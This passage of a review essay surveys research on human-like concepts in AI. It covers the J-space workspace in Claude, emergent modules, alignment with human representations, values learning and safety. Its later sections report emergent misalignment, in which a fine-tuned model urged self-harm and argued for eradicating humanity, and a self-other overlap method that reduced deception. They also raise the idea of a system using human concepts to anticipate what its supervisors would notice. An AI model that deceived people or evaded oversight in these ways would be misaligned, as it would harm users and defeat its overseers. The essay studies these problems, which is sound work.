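
*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the vector at layer *l*, and *h*(final) is the vector in the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying a vector by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Each word therefore has its own direction in the model's internal space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that one can make by adding up a few of these directions.

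Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers then checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. They split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered two-step questions like the one about the spider.

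| Part swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to the two-step question comes first |
|---|---|---|
| the word's own direction | 88% | 60% |
| the part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| the remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the first test, the J-space part typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation in the concept's vector. Much of the effect of swapping the remainder also passed through the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values fixed, the figure for swapping the remainder fell from 28% to 6%.

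A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, main language and continent. This kind of causal test, described earlier, checks whether changing one internal state alters several inferences together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, so the J-space captures some concepts much better than others.

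Some processing does not depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active word directions in a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. Performance in mathematics fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

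The J-space also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were active at once across all the layers, and one or two within any single layer. To test how widely the contents spread, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Switching off the 1% of attention components that carried J-space information most strongly cut the rate at which it reported the concept from 54% to 9%. The next processing step also amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. That figure is harder to interpret, because the Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on later layers, which might itself favour strongly amplified ones.

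Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, consider the finding a landmark. They discussed it with the Anthropic team before publication, and some later experiments partly answered their questions. Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops of activity, while a language model passes information forwards through its layers and can loop back only by reading what it has written. The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. When Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names in the input, the model switched sharply to one of them about a third of the way through its layers. This resembles the predicted effect but does not fully establish it.

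Gurnee and colleagues found a shared channel but no separate, self-contained modules that use it, and they don't claim that the model reproduces the whole architecture. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single word or word fragment. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps show that the method works on other models but doesn't test the larger claims.

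### Does anyone need to build the structure in?

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in six open models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks that they expected to use four different networks in the human brain, and looked for the neurons that mattered most for each task.

Each neuron is scored using pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The score is the difference between the neuron's activity on the two problems, multiplied by how strongly the model's answer depends on that neuron. If its activity is 2.0 on one problem and 0.5 on the other, and the dependence is 0.4, the score is 0.6. A neuron that responds equally to both problems scores zero, however active it is.

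Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with the values from the alternative problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
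| social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Nobody designed these divisions or trained the models to form them. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 can distinguish words about people from words about objects, so the finer divisions in the larger models probably reflect more than vocabulary.

The four divisions are not cleanly separated. The top neurons for two tasks of the same kind overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Neurons for different kinds of reasoning are also in the same layers. For many of the tasks, nobody has used brain scans to check that people use the network Han and colleagues assigned to them.

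Together with the workspace result, this is fairly strong evidence that a large language model can develop some of the mind's division of labour without anyone designing it. It weakens the case for building in specialised modules just to make a model capable, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. Han and colleagues suggest that separating different kinds of computation stops them from interfering with one another, and that any system doing such varied work would face the same pressure to separate them. They may be right, but every model in both studies learned from human writing. People write about physical events, other people's motives and mathematics in different ways, so the division could come partly from the text.

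Developers might still want to build the structure in so that they know where it is. To switch off most of MiCRo's mathematical reasoning, they can remove one labelled module. In an ordinary model, they first have to find the relevant neurons or directions, using methods that miss some of them, and may have to search again after further training. AlKhamissi and colleagues have shown that models with labelled modules lose little performance at sizes up to three billion parameters. The models in which Han and colleagues found modules are at least eight times larger, and nobody appears to have tested whether built-in modules would be as easy to separate at that size, or whether the loss in performance would remain small.

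## Do human-like representations improve learning and robustness?

An example helps a student only if the student sees what it resembles. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would learn little because he groups them differently. If vision models are like students in this respect, those that share people's representations should need fewer labelled pictures to learn a new category, and they might also be harder to fool.

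### Learning over a noisy line

Suppose a teacher, Alice, has seen a new object and a student, Bob, hasn't. Alice can describe it only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a robin than a trout?" Each answer carries one bit of information. If Bob represents familiar objects exactly as Alice does, the number of answers he needs to place the new object among them grows in proportion to *d* log *n*, where *n* is the number of familiar objects and *d* is the number of dimensions in which they differ.

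Now suppose Bob would give the opposite answer to a fraction ε of these questions. For him, learning from Alice is like listening over a telephone line that flips each answer with probability ε. Information theory gives the amount of useful information that gets through per answer:

*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Bob therefore needs at least 1/*C* times as many answers.

| Questions on which Bob disagrees with Alice | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
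|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show why a badly misaligned student could learn quickly. If Bob disagrees with Alice 90% of the time, he can reverse everything she tells him and be right 90% of the time. Because class labels can be translated into questions of this kind, Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict a U-shaped relation for image classifiers, in which models that match people very well or very badly learn better from a few examples than those in between.

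The low-agreement end of the U-shaped curve is hard to apply to real models. A model that disagreed with people about nearly every triplet would have to judge a robin more similar to a hammer than to a penguin, and make similar reversals everywhere else. A model whose concepts were strange but not reversed would agree with people on closer to 50% of triplets. Real disagreements are also less damaging than random noise because they are consistent. If a student gives colour too much weight, a few examples can teach the student to discount it, but no student can learn to predict random noise. A misaligned model could therefore learn well as long as it represents the distinctions that matter, even weakly.

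### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 vision models matched human judgements of similarity, using more than 425,000 judgements from about 1,200 people on six sets of pictures that Peterson and colleagues had collected. They tested how well each model learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, from one to 80 examples per class. The five models that matched people best learned far better than the five whose match was closest to average. The five that matched people worst also tended to learn better than those average models.

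Robustness tests showed the same pattern. The table gives accuracy on photographs that classifiers usually mislabel (ImageNet-A), on paintings, toys and other renditions of objects (ImageNet-R), and on black-and-white sketches.

| Test | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
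| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect because they aren't adjusted for some models being better classifiers in general. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on the three tests. After adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found correlations of 0.17 to 0.24 between robustness and the squared distance of a model's alignment from the average. This accounts for about 3% to 6% of the variation between models. For learning CIFAR-100 from one example per class, the figure was about 20%, which is a lot for a single property. The relation was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

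The data fit the theorem less closely than the shared U shape suggests. The bottom of the U is at 50% disagreement in the theorem, but at the average model's level of alignment in the analysis. The good results at low alignment may also come largely from one family of models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that every BEiT model, a type that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Their list contains four BEiT models, which could be most of the five least aligned models. Their training method seems to me a likelier reason for their success than a reversed version of human similarity.

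Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They also warn that raising a model's alignment from low to medium might make the model worse, and that human representations may not help in fields such as protein folding, where people have poor intuitions. A correlation is weak support for "sufficient", though, because better training may have made the most human-like models both human-like and robust.

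### Which judgements help with which tasks

Changing a model's representations and retesting it gives better evidence of cause. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several well-known vision models on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People chose which of two variants looked more like a reference picture, and the dataset includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

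For each triplet, training minimised

max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected variant − distance to the chosen variant))

If the rejected variant is 0.30 from the reference and the chosen one is 0.28, the loss is 0.03. The loss falls to zero once the rejected variant is at least 0.05 farther from the reference than the chosen one, so triplets on which the model's distances already clearly match human judgments don't affect training.

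| Task | Effect of tuning on human judgements |
|---|---|
| counting objects | smaller errors in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| finding the same garment in a shop's photographs | better for all six models; the best rose from 13.5% to 23.4% |
| marking which pixels belong to which kind of thing | better in 16 of 20 comparisons |
| estimating depth | better in 27 of 36 comparisons |
| classifying everyday pictures | worse in 35 of 42 comparisons, by up to 6.7 points |

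On medical and satellite images, results were mixed and most changes were small. Gains depended on the starting model. All four declines in performance at marking pixels came from DINOv2, which had already seen some of the test collections during its original training. On the garment task, performance rose quickly with tuning, then declined after about 1,000 steps, although it stayed above that of the original model.

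The pattern fits what people were judging. Someone who compares two pictures of the same scene notices how many birds there are and which way they face, so training on such comparisons makes a model more sensitive to number and pose. But two breeds of dog in the same pose look alike, and a model that learns to represent them more similarly will be worse at naming the breed. Muttenthaler and colleagues' AligNet, which started from judgements about what things are, improved one-shot classification and robustness, while CogAlign reduced its models' accuracy on some general tests. "Human-like" is therefore too broad a description to predict whether a model will improve at a given task.

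### Learning from pictures as people do

A model trained to agree with people about similarity might also learn new categories as people do. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested this with 86 models and two experiments. In one, 91 people saw 120 pictures and gave each to one of two cartoon dinosaurs, learning after every choice whether that dinosaur wanted it. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures that brought different rewards. Both experiments later served as tests of meta-learning.

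The researchers simulated a learner by fitting a linear model to a network's representations of the pictures seen so far and using it to predict the next one. They then measured how well these predictions explained people's choices. Almost every network did better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Many of them predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the hidden rules did, partly because they made some of the same mistakes as people. CLIP models kept their advantage over models trained on pictures alone when both used the same 15 million images, although captions may supply information that pictures lack.

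Demircan and colleagues also compared three kinds of human-aligned model with matching models without that training. None of the three methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. DreamSim had learned from NIGHTS, the same judgements that helped Sundaram and colleagues' models to count. gLocal and a method called harmonization raised accuracy on the tasks themselves, on average, but gLocal's result is hard to interpret because it had learned from the THINGS judgements, which also supplied the hidden rules.

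A model that matches human similarity judgements more closely doesn't reliably learn more like people do, and a model can get better at a task without becoming more like the people who do it.

### Looking where people look

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) introduced harmonization. It concerns which parts of a picture matter for recognising an object, rather than similarity. In an online game called ClickMe, players had revealed the parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures that they thought would help a partner recognise the object. They mostly chose faces for animals and functional parts for tools, such as the blade of a shovel. The researchers then calculated how strongly each pixel affected each network's answer.

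Of 84 networks, the one that best matched people reached only 38% of the agreement between people. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture. Agreement with people had also fallen among the more accurate networks. The most accurate one, at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22% on agreement, the same as a network with only 63% accuracy.

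Fel and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between a network's map and the human one, at several levels of blur. The four networks they trained this way became both more accurate and more human-like than ordinary versions of the same networks, so the trade-off among existing networks is not inevitable. But on Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks, networks that matched the ClickMe maps better tended to predict people's choices less well, with a correlation of −0.48, which suggests that a network can look where people look without organising objects as they do.

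### Are human-like models harder to attack?

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misclassify it. A network that saw images as people do should therefore resist such attacks. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) cites in support a study by Joel Dapello and colleagues, who trained a model to match activity in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques and reported that it became more robust to attack and behaved more like people.

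Later tests give this idea limited support. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 vision models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods. The strongest attack could change each colour value by at most one step out of 255. They compared the results with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks.

| Kind of benchmark | Most variation in robustness it explained |
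|---|---|
| similarity to activity in primate brains | 13% |
| similarity to human behaviour | 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack |
| performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures | 27% |

Ordinary performance was thus a better guide to robustness than resemblance to brains or people. Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness much more strongly than the averages did, especially benchmarks of texture and shape, such as whether a network relies on shape when shape and texture conflict. These are worth following up, but with 106 benchmarks a few strong correlations are likely by chance. Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven models with a first stage built to imitate the visual cortex, an earlier design of Dapello's. AutoAttack could not run on them because they hide the gradients that attackers follow, so reports may have overstated their robustness.

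The link from robustness to human-like representations is no stronger. Adversarial training makes a network robust by including adversarially altered pictures in its training data. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine networks trained this way with activity in the macaque visual cortex and found them no more similar to it than other networks were, although they had become less similar to ordinary networks.

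Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures that robust classifiers would label differently. They adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the picture as, for example, a lion and another confidently labelled it as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to separate it from another classifier, while the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

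The figures near 50% are partly a result of the test's design. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must pick one, exactly one classifier agrees with the person, so the average for the four had to be about 50%. A human-like classifier would still have stood out from the others, and none did. Results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search selected pictures that are hard for this kind of model.

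Other ways of making a model generalise can also make it less human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that training transformers on more heavily altered copies of images, a common way to improve performance on new images, made them agree less with people's judgements of visual distortion.

### Human structure or extra training?

When a model improves after training on human judgements, the cause may be the human structure in those judgements, but it may also be the additional training, the different pictures or the new objective. Any informative signal might have had the same effect.

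| Control | Explanation it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| the same number of triplets made from ImageNet labels | any further training on triplets helps | Sundaram and colleagues |
| a starting model that had already learned from generated pictures | the generated pictures help, not the judgements | Sundaram and colleagues |
| the same pictures with answers that differ from people's | the pictures help, whatever the answers | the gLocal researchers |

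The results count against the simplest versions of the extra-training explanation. Training on ImageNet triplets barely changed performance on counting and garment search, the two tasks on which NIGHTS helped most. Training on THINGS triplets made both worse, even though people had judged those too. The model that had already learned from generated pictures improved at both tasks with NIGHTS, as the others did. Training on non-human answers also didn't help in the gLocal experiments.

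None of these controls shows whether NIGHTS improved counting because its answers came from people. The ImageNet triplets use different pictures as well as a different source of answers, so the gain could come from practice at telling apart pictures that vary in number and pose. Researchers could test this by keeping the NIGHTS pictures and taking the answers from another vision model, or from a simple rule such as "choose the variant with the same number of objects". If counting improved as much, the human judgements would have been unnecessary. The equivalent control for AligNet would be to train the students with the same SigLIP model before it had learned from human judgements. For harmonization, it would be to use the average ClickMe map, which would train the network to look at the centre but contains nothing about any particular picture.

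*Beginning with You* (2025) used NIGHTS at the very start of a model's training. The gains were largest on tests with objects like those in the triplets, as one would expect if the model were partly just learning about those objects. The paper proposes repeating the training with 200 to 20,000 triplets, which would show how many judgements are worth collecting. But more triplets mean both more human structure and more training, so each amount would need a matching set of non-human answers for comparison.

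Researchers could also produce human-like structure without using human similarity judgements, then test whether the benefits follow. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into 2 to 64 broad classes, which were derived from other networks' representations or from raw pixels. These networks matched the THINGS judgements better than any others in the comparison. If they also learned new categories from fewer examples than equally accurate networks with less human-like structure, that advantage could not come from extra information from human judges.

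The human-structure explanation also implies that gains should be largest on tasks whose right answer depends on how people see things. One such task is working out from someone's brain activity which picture they are looking at, and *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that human-aligned models do it better. But Sundaram and colleagues also found gains in depth estimation, even though the distance to a wall doesn't depend on anyone's concepts. This suggests that human judgements sometimes help simply by making a model give more weight to features it had underused.

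## Would sharing human concepts make an advanced system safer?

Suppose a company asks an AI system to negotiate contracts without misleading anyone. The company's lawyers could forbid some tactics, such as quoting false prices, but they couldn't think of them all. A system that shared people's concept of misleading someone would also avoid tactics the lawyers had missed, such as burying a bad figure among a hundred good ones. This matters more as systems become more capable, because they can find more ways to obey an instruction's wording while defeating its purpose.

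People could also check such a system's reasoning. A supervisor who read "bury the bad figure" in its plan would understand the phrase and could stop the system.

### Learning values from ratings

If values depend on concepts, an agent with human-like concepts should need less correction to learn what people value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalises it for stealing sweets. The robot should conclude that similar actions are wrong too, without having to try them.

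The researchers took 50 actions from a dataset of moral scenarios, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and asking a police officer for directions. In one survey, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. In another, 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, fairness or one of seven other qualities.

Each artificial agent had a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of it. It trained on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

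In Wynn and colleagues' mathematical analysis, an agent predicts the ratings of new actions with

ŷ = *K*ₙᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

Here *y* lists the ratings of the actions the agent has tried, *K* contains the similarities among those actions, and *K*ₙ contains their similarities to the new ones. Suppose the agent has tried stealing from the shopkeeper, which people rate 40 points below the midpoint of 50, and paying for a coffee, which they rate 30 points above it. If the agent represents these two actions as having nothing in common, it predicts a new action's rating by multiplying −40 by that action's similarity to the theft and +30 by its similarity to the coffee purchase, then adding both results to 50. The table uses invented numbers to predict the rating of refusing to pay a taxi driver.

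| How the agent groups actions | Similarity to stealing | Similarity to paying for coffee | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| as people do | 0.8 | 0.1 | 50 − 32 + 3 = 21 |
| by topic | 0.2 | 0.7 | 50 − 8 + 21 = 63 |

Both agents received the same feedback, but the second would cheat the driver because it groups taxi rides with other purchases.

In the real experiment, agents whose similarities matched people's more closely did better on the unfamiliar actions. The match correlated at 0.63 with the average morality rating of an agent's choices and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices (those people rated below 50). Results were in the same direction for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was an action's difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect varies too much from person to person.

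The results during practice were less clear. For four qualities, including morality and compassion, agents that matched people better made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra bad choices scored just below 50, and that these agents made far fewer severely bad ones. That may well be preferable, but the claim that these agents learn more safely then depends on how one counts harm.

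All 20 language models' similarities matched people's rather poorly, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.40. To test the effect of a closer match, Wynn and colleagues gradually blended each model's similarities with people's, and performance improved on every measure. This is better evidence of cause than the correlations are, because nothing else about the agents changed. However, people may have judged two actions similar partly because both were wrong, in which case their similarity ratings already contained some of the moral judgements that the agents had to learn.

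When nine large language models chose the actions themselves, they made almost no immoral choices, and the correlation with immoral choices shrank to −0.16. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences. The models had already learned most of people's moral judgements, so they had little to gain on this test, though a harder one might show a larger benefit.

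### Knowing what harm is and avoiding it

Wynn and colleagues' experiment shows that human-like concepts can help a system learn what people consider wrong. It doesn't show that a system will act on what it learns, because they built their agents to seek high ratings from people. A con artist may understand trust as well as his victims do and use that understanding to choose his lies. Similarly, a badly motivated system could use a human-like concept of suspicion to predict what its supervisors would notice.

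A defender of shared concepts can reply that a system needs a concept of harm before developers can train it to avoid harm. That is reasonable, but developers would still have to do that training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that current machine learning could reliably direct a system at an intended goal, even if the system had a concept that closely matched it.

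Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones, is some evidence that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge remains. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the security flaws alone can't explain the change.

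One interpretation is that the model still represented insecure code and violent advice as harmful, but training changed how it used that category. If so, human-like concepts could even help misconduct spread, because a model that represented a security flaw and an electric shock as unrelated would be less likely to generalize from one to the other.

### How well the finding has held up

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions on the subject of its training. If *r* is how often a model misbehaved before the training and *r*′ how often it did afterwards, its score is

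(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model that went from misbehaving 20% of the time to misbehaving 60% of the time would score 0.5. The table gives the average scores for five of the models and the change in their results on tests of ability.

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
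| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Comparison models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. But the original approach of training on insecure code looks weak here. Across the eight models, it produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from Betley's study, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted only because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

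Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the popular idea that the model adopts an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured each of 822 prompts' distance from the harmful training examples in the model's internal space. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts drew worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. This figure is inflated because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. They also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, which is hard to explain if the model was responding only to the harm.

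Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found more evidence of a common mechanism. They trained three copies of a small model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In each copy, they replaced the output of five attention heads, the components that pass information between words, with the output of those heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. All three datasets consist of advice, so the results fit Li and colleagues' account equally as well as they fit one based on a general concept of harm.

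The studies leave little doubt that a small amount of training can make some models behave much worse in general. They don't measure whether a model still has its concept of harm after that training. Researchers could test this by asking models odd-one-out questions about harmful actions before and after fine-tuning.

### Representing others as oneself

Some researchers hope to narrow the gap between understanding and motive by changing how a model represents other people. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method inspired by research on empathy. The researchers run a model on a prompt about itself and a matching prompt about someone else, then fine-tune it to reduce the difference between its internal activity in the two cases.

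The study tested three language models on a scenario in which a burglar wants to know which room contains a valuable object. After training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. Training took about 65 minutes for all three models with five random starting points each.

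The reductions are large, but it isn't clear that they reflect honesty. Many people would think it right to mislead a burglar. A model could also give the true answer because it no longer distinguishes what it knows from what the burglar knows, and a helpful assistant needs that distinction. For example, an assistant that attributed its own knowledge to Alice would have no reason to tell her that the building on her way to the bakery is unlocked.

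The comparison with empathy is also weak because people who feel someone else's pain as their own try to relieve it only because they dislike pain. If a model doesn't object to being deceived, representing others as it represents itself would give it no reason to be honest. The method would be more convincing if it also reduced deception in long tasks where lying helped the model reach a goal, without making the model worse at working out what other people believe.

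### Concepts that people lack

Advanced systems may also form useful concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess by playing only against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal activity for concepts that were new to people. They kept those that another program could learn and that did not appear in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

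This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn some machine concepts they don't already know. But only four players took part, and practice might explain some of their improvement. They were also among the best chess players in the world, and chess has clear rules and a definite result. An official reviewing an AI system's economic plan would have less expertise to build on and might wait years to learn whether the plan had worked.

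Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts. Describing a machine concept in existing words may force it into the nearest human category, just as calling a whale a fish would lead someone to expect gills. A new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already understand what both words stand for, so they were teaching the machine. Learning a word for a concept that only the machine has would be harder, because people couldn't tell at first whether they had understood it.

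Designers who confine a system to human concepts, as Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation would more or less do, may lose the discoveries that make an advanced system worth building. But if they let the system form its own concepts, they again have to translate its plans into human ones, and the translation is hard to check.

A compromise is to require shared concepts only where people state goals and check plans. A system that designs bridges could use its own concepts to search for a design, as long as it described the result in terms of loads and materials that engineers can test. This works when people can check the product without following the reasoning. It works less well for a long-term policy, where an unfamiliar concept might hide an effect that people would object to.

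### When human concepts run out

Even a shared concept can fail to cover a new case, as the old concept of land ownership did when aeroplanes arrived. In the AXRP interview, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a set of pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A system rewarded for the "happy" pictures could be learning to recognise either smiles or words. Then it encounters a frowning face labelled "happy". Armstrong calls this model splintering, because features that used to occur together no longer do.

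Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game, with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to run right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Armstrong wants a system to notice that getting the coin and running right are different goals, and to produce both as candidates. Most machine-learning systems produce only one. He thinks that getting the right goal onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list.

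Until the system knows which goal is right, it could compromise. Suppose it can't tell whether people want happy people or videos of happy people, and that each unit of its budget can either help one person or make 100 videos. With 100 units, a system that added up people and videos would make 10,000 videos and help nobody. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the two totals instead, which gives diminishing returns to each. The best plan is now to spend 50 units on each. If happy people were the right goal, this plan wastes half the budget but still helps 50 people.

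The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that some candidate goals are exact opposites. Someone who wants more money in her bank account today presumably wants the same tomorrow, but her past behaviour also fits a preference that reverses tomorrow. Averaging the two would leave the system indifferent. Armstrong replies that the system should discount reversals that happen for no reason, as people do with "grue". Human values rarely reverse like that, and people would reject such a change if asked. This answer is sensible, but it relies on a human sense of what counts as a reason, which the system would also need to share.

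People have sometimes successfully extended a concept to new cases. Armstrong's example is the American declaration that "all men are created equal", which later generations extended to women's right to vote. Other concepts split, as when the everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity and to the study of how heat feels. Armstrong doesn't believe there is a single true set of human values to be discovered, so he thinks no theory can guarantee either success or failure. The question therefore has to be settled largely by experiment, and most of the experiments he describes involve simple pictures.

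### How alien would the concepts be?

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions suggests that many different minds would form similar concepts. He and Yudkowsky disagree about where human and machine concepts would differ. In a 2024 exchange, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an advanced system. He expects less overlap for concepts about actions, and least for those that depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort, but a system that never experiences effort might instead record which of seven kinds of method would solve a problem. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, depend heavily on such facts about the mind.

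Wentworth agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. But a system that had to predict people might still need the concept, and developers could then perhaps use it. He also expects the first uses of powerful AI to be in science and engineering, where such concepts matter less. He has since come to doubt that corrigibility depends on them at all. When people pursue a goal only as a means to an end, they already have to leave room for their other aims, and he thinks this ordinary feature of planning may be most of what corrigibility requires.

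Results from language models give Wentworth's reply some support. Even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's ratings of words more closely on emotion, which depends on inner experience, than on the senses. But predicting how people rate the word "grief" is different from using a concept of grief to plan. Yudkowsky is concerned about much more capable systems, which may plan with concepts that no human text describes.

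Partial overlap with human concepts is more worrying than none. A system that shared no concepts with people would be slow to become dangerous, because it couldn't learn physics from their textbooks. A system with partial overlap could have enough human concepts to use human science but still lack those needed to understand what people mean by a good life.

### Human faults

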